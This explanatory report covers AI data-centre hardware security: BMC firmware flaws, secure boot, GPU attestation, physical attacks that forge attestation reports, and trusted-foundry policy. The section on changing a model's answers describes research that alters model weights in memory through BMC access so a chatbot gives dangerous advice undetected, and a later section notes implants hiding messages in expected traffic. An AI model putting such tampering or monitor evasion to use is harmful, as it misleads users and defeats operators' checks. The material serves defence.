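5. Each time the BMC starts, its root of trust checks the signature on the first piece of stored firmware and runs that piece only if the signature is valid.
6. That piece checks the next one, and so on until all the firmware is running. If a check fails, the BMC stops or loads a backup copy.

Signed updates protect only the normal way of installing firmware. Secure boot can also catch changes made another way, such as by writing to the storage chip while the server was in transit.

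According to Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025), Supermicro's update check uses a 512-bit hash and a 4,096-bit signing key. Finding an altered file with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2^512 attempts, so attackers look for mistakes in the software that applies the check or try to steal the private key.

Even when both checks work perfectly, they show only that the manufacturer signed the firmware. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the device needs a separate rule against reinstalling it. Neither check stops an intruder who exploits a flaw in genuine firmware while it is running. A manufacturer could also add a backdoor to its own firmware and sign it, and both checks would accept it.

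### Flaws in BMC firmware

Most public reports about BMCs describe flaws that an intruder could exploit, not attacks known to have happened. One case between the two is a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that the US company AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw (CVE-2024-54085) lets an attacker get into a BMC without a valid password and has the maximum severity score of 10. The affected machines included the HPE Cray XD670, a server that holds eight NVIDIA accelerators.

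AMI released a fix in March 2025, but each server maker then had to build it into its own firmware, and each operator had to install the update. In June 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that it has evidence attackers have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. The listing doesn't identify the attackers or their victims. It also doesn't establish that anyone altered a BMC's firmware, because someone who gets into a BMC may only want to steal data or switch servers off.

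Supermicro's update checks are a better test of how well manufacturers repair such flaws. NVIDIA's security researchers found the first flaw in these checks, which let a BMC accept an altered update as genuine. Binarly, which sells firmware-scanning software, then examined the fix. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), written for Binarly, describes what followed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
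| January 2025 | Supermicro discloses the flaw and issues a patch |
| July 2025 | Binarly reports that the patch doesn't block every way around the check, and that other Supermicro products have a similar flaw |
| September 2025 | Supermicro discloses both new problems and patches them |
| January 2026 | Supermicro issues a third round of patches, because Binarly has got past both of the September ones |

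Binarly's researchers repeatedly got their own code to run as the BMC started. One of the later flaws let them do this whether or not the root of trust was enabled. Ivanov reviewed the January 2026 code and concluded that it finally fixes the problem and prevents downgrades to vulnerable versions.

Two of Ivanov's reservations remain. Supermicro signed the new firmware with the same private keys as before, so the old, vulnerable files still carry valid signatures, and only other checks block their installation. On one of the two boards Ivanov examined, the repaired check also runs in a less protected part of the BMC than the original, so an intruder with full control of the BMC's operating system might be able to bypass it.

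The flaws affected hundreds of Supermicro products, by Binarly's count, but an attacker needed administrator rights on the server or its BMC to exploit them. That is a real obstacle for an outsider. It is less of one for a customer who rents a whole server and normally has administrator rights on it, unless the provider blocks access to the BMC. The main danger is that someone with brief access could keep it permanently. heise's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reports that Supermicro had seen no sign of attacks when it disclosed the September flaws. These flaws are therefore strong evidence that signed updates can fail, but not that anyone has tampered with Supermicro servers. (They also have no bearing on Bloomberg's disputed story about spy chips.)

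In a discovery that may matter more to operators, Binarly's researchers used physical access to a different Supermicro board to install firmware that Supermicro had not signed, and the BMC ran it. The BMC chip's root-of-trust feature could have prevented this, but it was not enabled. An operator who reads only the chip's specifications could easily assume that the protection is working.

Attackers can reach many BMCs without first getting into a data centre. In August 2026 runZero, which finds and catalogues devices on networks, reported more than a dozen new BMC flaws and about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post published the following month, described critical flaws in OpenBMC, open-source firmware that NVIDIA and other companies adapt for their servers. Some of the flaws let an attacker bypass the login, and others let someone with limited access gain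 more.

The 86,000 figure is a count of BMCs exposed to the internet, not of compromised ones. Some will have been patched, and many probably have nothing to do with AI. The figure also understates how many BMCs are at risk, because an intruder already inside a company's network may be able to reach BMCs that aren't on the internet. Server makers advise customers to put BMCs on a separate network for this reason.

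### Altered firmware found on working equipment

The clearest public case of a compromised BMC came from Iran. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malicious code in iLO, the BMC that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) builds into its servers. Attackers used the code, which Amnpardaz named iLOBleed, to wipe the servers' disks. Amnpardaz believed they had been using it since 2020.

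When an administrator tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed blocked the update but displayed the new version number, so checking the version number alone would not have revealed the problem. One visible clue was that the login page still had the old version's design. Amnpardaz noted that the affected server generations had no secure boot anchored in hardware. HPE introduced that protection in the next generation.

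Amnpardaz is the main source for this case, so the scale of the attack is hard to judge. The case is still much stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because the company recovered the malicious firmware from victims' servers and published a detailed analysis.

More recent and better-documented attacks targeted Cisco's ASA firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. In September 2025 Cisco, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that a skilled group had broken into ASA 5500-X firewalls through previously unknown flaws. Cisco linked the group to ArcaneDoor, an espionage campaign discovered in 2024. In some cases the intruders had altered the firmware that starts the firewall, so their access survived restarts and software updates. The NCSC published an analysis of the malicious start-up code, which it called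 RayInitiator, and of a second program that ran in memory.

All three organisations connected the altered start-up firmware with a lack of secure boot. Cisco reported seeing such changes only on models it had released before it developed the feature. The NCSC's analysis describes RayInitiator on models without secure boot, and CISA's emergency directive explained that secure boot on Cisco's newer Firepower devices would detect this kind of change. The three worked together on the case, so their findings aren't independent.

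Secure boot probably made a difference, but the pattern doesn't prove it. Cisco had seen no successful break-ins of any kind on the models with secure boot, although some of those models ran software with the same flaws. The attackers may have tried and failed to alter the start-up firmware on those models, or they may have concentrated on old firewalls for other reasons. Several of the compromised models were at or near the end of Cisco's support.

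Secure boot does not prevent every kind of persistence. In April 2026 CISA and the NCSC described another piece of malware, FIRESTARTER, which had survived software updates on a US government agency's Firepower device, even though Firepower models have secure boot. The 2025 finding therefore applies only to altered start-up firmware and does not rule out an intruder keeping access to a newer model.

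### Changing a model's answers

In these cases, the attackers wiped disks or gained access to networks. An experiment published on October 29, 2026 tested whether someone who had compromised an AI server's infrastructure could also change what a chatbot tells its users. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the experiment as joint work with NVIDIA. Lyngaas (2026) reported the results for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

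*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) describes an attack on an NVIDIA computing platform that let researchers change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, while the model was running. The attack required access to a BMC or a DPU network card, and it worked only with certain protections switched off.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes one case in which an altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another in which it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

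Users probably wouldn't notice altered weights, since they see only the answer and have nothing to compare it with. More worryingly, the operator's usual checks can also miss the change. An operator may check the hash of a model file before loading it, but the server then copies the weights into memory, where an intruder can alter them without touching the file. The report calls this an "integrity gap", according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). Comparing firmware with genuine copies wouldn't reveal altered weights either, although it might reveal how the intruder got in.

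The change also has to be small to stay hidden. In an earlier experiment called GPUHammer, researchers flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card and reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%, as Eclypsium recounts. An operator would soon notice a drop that large, but a model that gives wrong answers on only a few subjects could pass most quality tests. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, mentions another possibility from the report, that a coding model could be nudged towards writing insecure code.

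The experiment shows that this kind of attack is possible, but it gives little evidence of how likely one is. The attacker needs deep access first, and someone with that much access could also steal the model or shut the server down. Geller reports that the easiest target is the host machine that runs the model, including its operating system and drivers, so an intruder might change a model's answers without altering any firmware.

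An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block them, according to 何. These protections limit which parts of a server's memory each device can read or change. Eclypsium answered that security controls work only as well as operators configure and use them, Kalaycı reports. Both may be right, and how much the experiment should worry an operator depends mostly on how often real data centres leave these protections off. No public count appears to exist, but the Supermicro board with its root of trust switched off suggests that it does happen.

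Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Eclypsium sells firmware security, and NVIDIA had just announced a security platform intended to protect against hardware attacks and monitor AI agents. These interests are a reason to be wary of claims about how common the danger is, but less of a reason to doubt the result, since NVIDIA gains little from showing that its own equipment can be attacked. CNN asked two independent hardware-security experts to review the findings, and both considered them credible.

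The most direct defence is to switch on the memory protections and confirm that they are working. Patching BMCs and DPUs and keeping them off networks that outsiders can reach makes it harder for an attacker to get the access the attack needs. Geller adds that AI developers need to protect their infrastructure and that their business customers should check that the developers do. Customers who rent a model over the internet can't inspect the server, so in practice they have to ask the provider for evidence.

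### Comparing firmware with a known-good copy

Operators most often check firmware by comparing hashes. A tool copies the firmware from a device, calculates its hash and looks it up in a list of hashes from genuine versions. The check is quick and inexpensive enough to run on every server. Eclypsium sells a service that compares devices with more than 30 million known-good files. An unfamiliar hash may indicate tampering, but it may also belong to a new version or one the manufacturer customised for a large buyer.

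The main weakness is that the device being checked often supplies the copy. Malicious firmware could hand over a clean file, much as iLOBleed displayed a false version number. (The next section explains how signed reports from a separate root of trust try to solve this problem.)

A comparison can also miss problems outside the data it covers. For example, one of the counterfeit Cisco switches would have passed a check of its main software file, which was genuine. Settings and logs differ between machines, so they have no single correct hash, and an intruder may be able to hide something among them. Malicious code that exists only in memory doesn't change the stored firmware.

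Binarly also recommends downloading update files only from the manufacturer's website and checking each file's hash before installing it. These steps protect against files altered in transit. They can't detect malicious firmware already on the device, and they don't help if an intruder has replaced both the file and the published hash on the website.

### Reading the storage chip directly

A technician can switch the server off, connect a reader to the storage chip and copy its contents without relying on the suspect firmware. This would have exposed iLOBleed, because the malicious code could not have changed what the reader received. It is the most reliable way to find altered firmware in that chip.

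Reading the BMC's storage chip with an external reader can still miss tampering elsewhere in the server. Many other devices have their own firmware, and an intruder can alter a network card's firmware without changing the BMC's chip. Some firmware is stored inside a processor, where an ordinary reader can't access it, and some is encrypted. Switching the server off for the inspection also erases any malicious code held only in memory, along with the evidence of it. The technician needs the kind of access that Binarly's researchers used to install unsigned firmware, so the inspection creates an opportunity for tampering.

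In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, reading just the BMC chip in each of the 12,500 servers would take 6,250 hours if each chip took 30 minutes. That is about three years of work for one full-time technician. As with counterfeits, a random sample can reveal widespread tampering but is likely to miss a targeted attack. If an intruder had altered only one server, a random sample of 299 would have a 2.4% chance of including it. Direct reading is therefore most useful when an operator has reason to suspect a particular machine.

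### Watching management traffic

Network monitoring can provide that reason. A BMC should communicate with only a few addresses, such as the operator's management system and an update server. If it contacts an unknown address, or someone logs in to it from an unexpected place, monitoring software can raise an alarm. The method covers every BMC on the network at once and doesn't require staff to open or switch off any servers. It can also catch an intruder who is exploiting a flaw but hasn't altered any firmware.

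Network monitoring detects malicious code only if the code communicates while someone is watching. One implant that the NSA placed in intercepted equipment first sent a signal back after several months, so a week of monitoring after delivery would have missed it. An intruder can also hide messages in traffic that the operator expects, or send them through the server's main network connection instead of the one used by its baseboard management controller (BMC). Code that only wipes disks on a set date, or makes one lasting change to a model's weights, may not need to send anything.

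The equipment that records the traffic can be compromised too. Cisco found that the intruders in the 2025 attacks had disabled logging on the firewalls and sometimes deliberately crashed them to hinder investigators. An operator who relied on those logs would have seen nothing unusual. Keeping a second record on separate equipment, ideally from another manufacturer, makes such concealment harder.

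## How hardware proves its identity and firmware by attestation

Compromised firmware can report false information about itself, so attestation relies for its report on the device's root of trust, which holds a secret key that the rest of the firmware can't read. The device signs a report on its identity and firmware with that key or one derived from it, and a verifier outside the device checks the report. The check needs no laboratory and doesn't damage the device, so an operator can run it on every accelerator. But it works only while the keys stay secret, and in 2025 researchers with physical access to servers obtained keys of this kind using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

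### One exchange between a GPU and a verifier

NVIDIA publishes only part of how attestation works on its GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out more of it by intercepting messages between an H100 accelerator and its software. An exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier collects the GPU's certificates. A certificate is a signed statement about who or what a public key belongs to. The H100 has a chain of five, running from the key that signs reports up to NVIDIA's root certificate.
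2. The verifier checks that the signatures link each certificate to the next. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has replaced the one on the server. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The verifier sends the GPU a new random number, called a nonce, and asks for a report.
4. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
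5. The verifier checks the signature and makes sure the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The verifier downloads the hashes that NVIDIA has published for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the hashes in the report.
7. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start work.

The nonce prevents someone from altering the firmware and then passing off a good report recorded earlier as a new one. If the nonce is 256 bits long, the chance that an old report contains the new nonce is 1 in 2^256.

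NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU's silicon during manufacture. The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives from its built-in secret and its firmware hashes, and uses the identity key to sign the attestation key's certificate. A fake GPU has no identity key that NVIDIA has certified, so it can't produce a valid report of its own.

According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the results also include the GPU's model, its unique identity number, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging features are enabled. Debugging features are worth checking because they can give an outsider privileged access, as the Microsemi dispute showed.

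A genuine GPU can fail attestation, so a failed check doesn't prove tampering. On some Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100), NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by permanently switching off part of it. NVIDIA warns that this repair changes the measurements, which can make attestation fail with older drivers.

### How the root of trust builds its measurements

Measurement follows the same chain as secure boot, starting with read-only code that the manufacturer built into the chip. Each piece of firmware hashes the next one before starting it, and the device records these hashes so that a verifier can later check which firmware it loaded.

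On the H100, a small security processor starts first. Its read-only code checks its firmware, and so does a separate security chip if the board has one. The security processor then checks the firmware of a second processor, which manages the GPU. Gu and colleagues couldn't see all the later steps because they take place inside the GPU. They also couldn't establish which processor produces the attestation report, since an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents name different ones.

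Many devices derive their keys using DICE, a standard from the industry body Trusted Computing Group. Suppose the chip starts with a built-in secret *s*₀, and the hashes of the first two pieces of firmware are *h*₁ and *h*₂. The device calculates

*s*₁ = F(*s*₀, *h*₁), then *s*₂ = F(*s*₁, *h*₂),

where F is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Each stage hands the next one only the new secret and locks or erases the old one. If someone changes a single bit of the first piece of firmware, *h*₁ changes, and so do both secrets and any keys made from them. The altered firmware can't work backwards to *s*₀, so it can't produce the keys that belong to the genuine version.

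The hashes describe the firmware when it was loaded, so, like secure boot, they don't detect an intruder who exploits a flaw in running firmware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the hardware prevents anyone from modifying the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. That would stop some of these attacks, but the genuine firmware could still have flaws. A flaw in the read-only code would be worse, because the manufacturer couldn't correct it in chips already sold.

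### Open designs and shared standards

A GPU's report covers only the GPU's own firmware and driver, a small part of the firmware in an AI server, so the GPU can pass attestation while the BMC on the same server is compromised. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a GPU in confidential mode blocks the BMC from customers' data and lets it see only basic information about the card's health. These restrictions reduce the harm a compromised BMC can do.

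To check the rest of the server, an operator needs reports from its other devices, which are made by many companies. A standard called SPDM defines the messages that devices use to exchange certificates, measurements and session keys. With SPDM, the operator doesn't need a different method for each manufacturer, but each manufacturer must still supply certificates and correct hashes for its own parts.

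Most roots of trust are proprietary, but Caliptra is an open design that chip companies can build into their own processors and accelerators. Its partners include Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* explains that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can get past a separate security chip on the board, and that a root of trust inside the main chip is much harder to defeat. Version 2.1 came out in October 2025 and added signatures meant to resist quantum computers, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). ABI Research, an analyst firm, expected adoption to speed up in 2026 but noted that no company had yet announced a product line using Caliptra.

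OpenTitan is another open design, which Google launched in 2019 with lowRISC, a British non-profit. It was first meant for a separate security chip, whereas Caliptra is a block inside a larger chip.

An open design lets outsiders look for backdoors in the root of trust, which they can't do with NVIDIA's closed one. It doesn't prove that the foundry built the published design, and it leaves the rest of the chip closed. Caliptra also relies on the rest of the chip for some of its information, and its specification lists the possibility that the chip sends it false measurements but gives no countermeasure. The specification excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package, and leaves it to manufacturers to protect the initial secrets in the factory.

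### NVIDIA's service and its newest accelerators

Customers can run their own verifier or use NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which checks the evidence in the cloud and returns a signed result. NVIDIA runs the service inside a protected environment that is itself attested, and collects the customer's IP address and the identity of each GPU. Intel offers an alternative service that, according to Intel (2026), could check NVIDIA's H100 and B200 together with the server's CPU by June 2026. Customers who use Intel's service or their own verifier rely less on NVIDIA's cloud, but every verifier still depends on NVIDIA to issue the certificates and publish the correct hashes.

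NVIDIA's attestation is closely tied to confidential computing, which is meant to hide a customer's data and code from whoever operates the server. The GPU depends on an Intel or AMD processor for part of this protection. The processor runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory so that the operator can't read it. The customer first checks a report from the processor, and software inside the virtual machine then checks the GPU.

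The newest generation, Rubin, is at an early stage. Red Hat (2026) said in May that confidential computing was available on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs "today, and Rubin in the future". NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* already lists all three as supported. Both may be accurate, because software companies often need time to support new hardware. No one appears to have published an independent examination of Rubin's attestation, so the public evidence comes from Hopper and Blackwell.

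Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data passing between them in confidential mode. This closes a gap in Hopper, which leaves that data unencrypted when a customer uses eight GPUs together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the GPU releases the keys for protected communication only after the whole attestation chain has passed.

*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) identified another gap in attestation, on servers with Blackwell B300 accelerators where several customers can each rent some of the GPUs and share the switches that connect them. A customer can verify the processor, the GPUs' confidential mode and the general health of the connections. The attestation evidence does not cover the software that manages the switches, its settings or the tables that control where data goes. Encryption should limit what an operator could learn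 by changing those tables, but the customer can't tell from this evidence whether anyone has changed them.

### What a valid report establishes

A valid NVIDIA attestation report shows that something with access to a genuine key signed it, and that its hashes match ones NVIDIA has published. This is narrower than NVIDIA's advertising, which presents its attestation tools as a way to "establish absolute trust" in GPUs.

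This makes attestation the strongest routine test against counterfeit accelerators. Copying a secret from inside a chip is much harder than copying a label, a box or a certificate of authenticity. A buyer can also test every unit in a delivery rather than a sample, and compare the identity numbers with the seller's list to find duplicates. Some kinds of counterfeit would still pass.

| Kind of counterfeit | Likely result of attestation |
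|---|---|
| Recycled | Passes, because the chip and its key are genuine |
| Relabelled | Exposed, because the report gives the real model |
| Overproduced | Fails if the factory couldn't get a certificate for the extra chip |
| Cloned | Fails, because the clone has no certified key |
| Out of specification | Passes if the chip received its certificate before it was rejected |
| Sold with forged papers | Passes, though the identity number may contradict the papers |

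Attestation is therefore weakest against a worn accelerator sold as new, which may be the most plausible kind of counterfeit in this market. It also works only on models that support it, so it would not have helped the victims of the fake RTX 4090 cards.

The buyer should run the test after delivery, on a server it controls. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* warns that an attacker can combine evidence from two machines so that it appears to come from one. A seller who runs the test and forwards the result has shown only that a genuine device exists somewhere. (Flashbots develops blockchain software that runs on other people's servers, so it has more reason than most companies to distrust the owner of a machine.)

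A valid report can't rule out a hardware trojan, because the hashes don't cover the circuits. It also can't show that the designer is honest. NVIDIA lists the H20 as supporting confidential mode, so Chinese buyers can probably attest the chips that their regulator accused of containing backdoors. But the regulator suspected NVIDIA itself, and the report would only confirm that the GPU has NVIDIA's key and runs NVIDIA's firmware.

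Outsiders can't easily settle such suspicions by probing a GPU. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100 in confidential mode to see how much the server's operator could still reach. Almost all returned zero, but 1,042 returned some other value. The researchers couldn't tell what most of these registers do, because NVIDIA doesn't document them. Nothing suggests they form a backdoor, but a customer has to take NVIDIA's word for their purpose.

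Attestation depends as much on the manufacturer's security as on its honesty. Someone who stole the key that NVIDIA uses to certify its GPUs could create valid identities for fake ones. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the secrets used to derive their processors' keys, and that a government could order them to hand them over. The essay calls this speculative, and neither company is known to have received such an order.

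Finally, a report can't show that the device's key has leaked, because a signature made with a stolen key is identical to a genuine one. The manufacturer can revoke the certificate only if it finds out about the theft.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in September and October 2025 showed how much depends on those keys. All three targeted the protected environments in Intel and AMD processors and required physical access to a server.

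- **Battering RAM.** Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham extracted sensitive data from protected Intel and AMD servers, using a device that cost less than €50, as KU Leuven announced.
- **WireTap.** Researchers obtained an Intel attestation key in under 45 minutes and used it to produce false reports that passed Intel's standard check, according to the essay on physical integrity. They used one to join a blockchain company's test network and receive a secret meant only for protected machines.
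- **TEE.fail.** Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University did much the same with newer Intel and AMD servers. The essay puts the time at about 15 minutes. One of their false reports contained nonsensical measurements but still received Intel's highest trust rating.

TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's confidential computing, which builds on the processor's virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that researchers showed keys stolen from processors could defeat GPU attestation, letting an attacker run AI work without the promised protection. These attacks weaken attestation as evidence of how a server is treating a customer's data, but they do little to weaken it as a test for counterfeits, because nobody appears to have publicly extracted an identity key from an NVIDIA GPU.

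Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise that their products will stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats them as out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that AMD plans no fix. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to an attack reported by researchers from KU Leuven and other universities.

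NVIDIA's position was less clear. In August 2025, two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed among NVIDIA's goals protection against "basic physical attacks", including attacks on the connection to the server's memory. They excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect that memory, and neither promises to do so against someone who can open the server. A customer who read only NVIDIA's paper could have expected more protection than the whole system provides.

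Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects the companies' defence, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". That is a fair criticism of the marketing, since a cloud provider has physical access to its own servers. But the companies did state the limit in their technical documents, and a product can be useful without stopping every attack. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is only mildly reassuring, because KU Leuven's researchers believe their own attack can be carried out without a trace.

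### What the companies can fix

According to the essay on physical integrity, updates can't repair the part of Intel's processors that TEE.fail exploits, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware. The researchers recommended software changes that would make the attack harder, but expected them to be expensive.

Some other flaws can be fixed, and a company may choose to fix them even if it considers the attack out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a different physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the processor's security controller. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as an extra precaution, because this attack was also out of scope.

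The companies do promise to protect against attacks that a malicious operator carries out through software, without physical access. Tom's Hardware describes a flaw in AMD processors that let a cloud provider secretly read a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* acknowledges the flaw and lists released and scheduled fixes. Customers need to check that their provider has installed the fix, and attestation can help by reporting the firmware version.

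Attestation reports don't show who controls a machine, and Flashbots and Intel have each proposed adding that information. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let a cloud provider sign a statement that a particular server belongs to it. The customer could then reject a valid report from a machine that doesn't belong to the provider. According to the essay on physical integrity, this is the most important near-term development, but Intel had not yet released the tools for it when the essay was written.

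### Protection from intruders and from owners

Attestation suits a customer who rents accelerators from a large cloud provider and worries mainly about remote intruders. An intruder who installs altered firmware over the internet will usually change the hashes, and has no physical access to the keys. The provider's physical security keeps most outsiders away from the servers. The essay describes six layers of it at Google's data centres, including armed guards and biometric checks. The provider also has a strong commercial reason not to attack its own customers, and an attack would normally require several employees, who might reveal it.

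An outside inspector who is checking on the owner of a data centre is in a much weaker position. The owner employs the guards, chooses the technicians and can open any server while the inspector is away. Its staff may be loyal, or afraid to talk. Platform Ownership Endorsement doesn't help, because it is the owner who signs the statement. (The section on AI agreements considers what else an inspector could use.)

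A technician also needs to extract the key only once, and 15 minutes was enough in the TEE.fail experiment. The owner could then restore the server and keep forging reports in its name until someone discovered the theft and revoked the certificate.

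## Trusted factories, parts records and checks on delivery

Attestation can't reveal a circuit added at the factory, and it can fail against someone who opens the server. A buyer can also try to prevent tampering by choosing who makes the hardware, recording where each part has been and inspecting the machine when it arrives. The US Defense Department has run a programme of trusted chip factories since 2004, and Apple has publicly described how it checks its own AI servers.

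### What accreditation covers

The Trusted Foundry programme began with a ten-year contract that made IBM the US Department of Defense's only supplier of secure chip manufacturing, according to Blessing's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). By 2007 the programme also covered companies that design, assemble, test and package chips. These companies can bid for work as trusted suppliers but are not guaranteed orders.

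The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), an office of the department, now runs the programme. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists the services it accredits, which range from chip design and mask making to foundry work, packaging and testing. An accredited supplier must be a reliable source of supply, document who has held the chips at every point, prevent tampering, and stop outsiders from studying how the chips work. DMEA assesses people and processes, so accreditation is evidence about a company, not about any particular chip.

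The department requires accredited suppliers only for chips designed, made or adapted for a specific military use. The requirement does not cover an accelerator that NVIDIA sells to everyone, even if an army buys it.

### Why the programme fell behind

IBM sold its chip factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015 and transferred its trusted foundry contract with the Defense Department to the new owner. GlobalFoundries' main investor was an arm of the United Arab Emirates government, so the US committee that reviews foreign investments had to approve the sale. Three years later, GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nm. As Blessing explains, the department then had no guaranteed source of leading-edge chips.

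GlobalFoundries is still the main trusted foundry for older processes. The government accredited its plant in Malta, New York, including its 12 nm process, in 2023, according to Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023). The Defense Microelectronics Activity announced that the company had also won a ten-year contract worth $3.13 billion. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that one leading-edge factory would cost $15–20 billion by 2020, so the whole contract would pay for about a fifth of one at most. The Defense Department buys too few chips to keep a foundry at the leading edge, so it depends on what commercial customers want.

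In 2024 the department tried to close the gap with Secure Enclave, a $3 billion award to Intel for leading-edge chips. In November 2025 Blessing questioned whether Intel would stay committed to 18A, its most advanced process at the time, and whether its foundry business would survive commercially. The department could lose its supplier because of a business decision, as it did in 2018. A secure production line at Intel also doesn't protect accelerators that TSMC makes.

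Blessing reports that, despite the rules, the department often let contractors skip trusted suppliers to save money or time.

### From trusting sites to testing parts

Defence planners have been moving for several years towards verifying hardware rather than relying on trusted suppliers. A 2021 NDIA paper argued that buyers should trust no component or supplier by default and should concentrate on verification and detection. Slides from a 2022 NDIA conference made a more cautious proposal, which was to use trusted suppliers where available and other methods where needed.

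The official policy since June 2025 is close to those slides. Under the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), each military service or agency can use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance", or another risk-based method that its head has approved. Evidence-based assurance means building a reasoned case from data, which can include test results, security features, the handling of licensed design blocks, precautions against counterfeits, and the use of an accredited supplier. Custom chips should still come from accredited suppliers when possible.

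In August 2026 the NSA published two technical reports, both in its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. One catalogues threats in 18 categories, including design software and licensed blocks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The other recommends protections for the first of three planned levels of assurance, which covers chips whose failure would reduce a US government capability but leave essential capabilities working. Rambus (2026), which sells security designs for chips, says programmes should do extra checks unless accredited suppliers do all the design and manufacturing.

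The reports mainly cover packages with a single die. Multi-chip modules, three-dimensional packaging and firmware are outside their main scope, though Rambus notes that parts of the advice may still apply. A Blackwell accelerator has two GPU dies and stacks of memory in one package, so it is among the products left for later guidance.

Testing parts is a sensible response to losing the leading-edge factory, but the available tests have serious limits on accelerators. Imaging destroys the chip and could take years, power measurements would miss a small trojan, and the design is secret. The case for trusting an accelerator would therefore rest mostly on documents, attestation and NVIDIA's own assurances. Blessing adds that senior officials can waive the new policy as well, and that no public document sets out how much trust is enough.

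### A ban on three Chinese suppliers

Congress has also chosen to exclude suppliers it distrusts. Starting December 23, 2027, Section 5949 of a 2022 defence law will bar federal agencies from buying products or services with chips traceable to three Chinese companies: SMIC, a foundry; CXMT, which makes main memory; and YMTC, which makes flash memory for drives. The council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed the details in February 2026 and took comments until April 20, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026).

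According to Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table*, the proposed rule covers the companies' affiliates, and the government can add more companies later. It applies to every purchase, including very small ones and ordinary commercial products. But it doesn't impose a blanket ban on contractors using such chips themselves, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*. An AI company that sells to the government could therefore still have them elsewhere in its data centres.

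In an AI server, the ban is more likely to affect memory modules, drives and small controller chips than the accelerator. A seller can evade it by replacing a CXMT marking with another brand's name, and the memory shortage makes this more tempting. Because the ban is based on who supplied a chip, it forbids even clean chips from YMTC and does not stop trojaned chips from approved suppliers.

### What a factory at home would secure

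Few accelerators are made entirely in one country. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, although it has started producing some NVIDIA chips in Arizona. Two of NVIDIA's three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American.

Having a US foundry make every GPU die for the accelerators the US government buys would help with some threats but not others.

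| Threat | Effect of moving the foundry to the US |
|---|---|
| A foreign government orders the foundry to alter chips | Much harder, because the factory and its staff are under US law |
| A foundry employee alters a mask | Somewhat harder if the factory vets its staff, but still possible |
| Someone changes the design before it reaches the foundry | None |
| Design software or a licensed block contains a trojan | None |
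| A memory maker or packaging plant abroad adds something | None, until that work moves too |
| Someone intercepts the server in transit | Slightly harder, if the journey is shorter |
| An intruder alters firmware after installation | None |

The foundry is still worth securing, because a change to one mask can affect every chip made with it. A domestic plant also protects against a blockade or an export ban, which may be the better reason to build one. Its chips should still go through the other checks.

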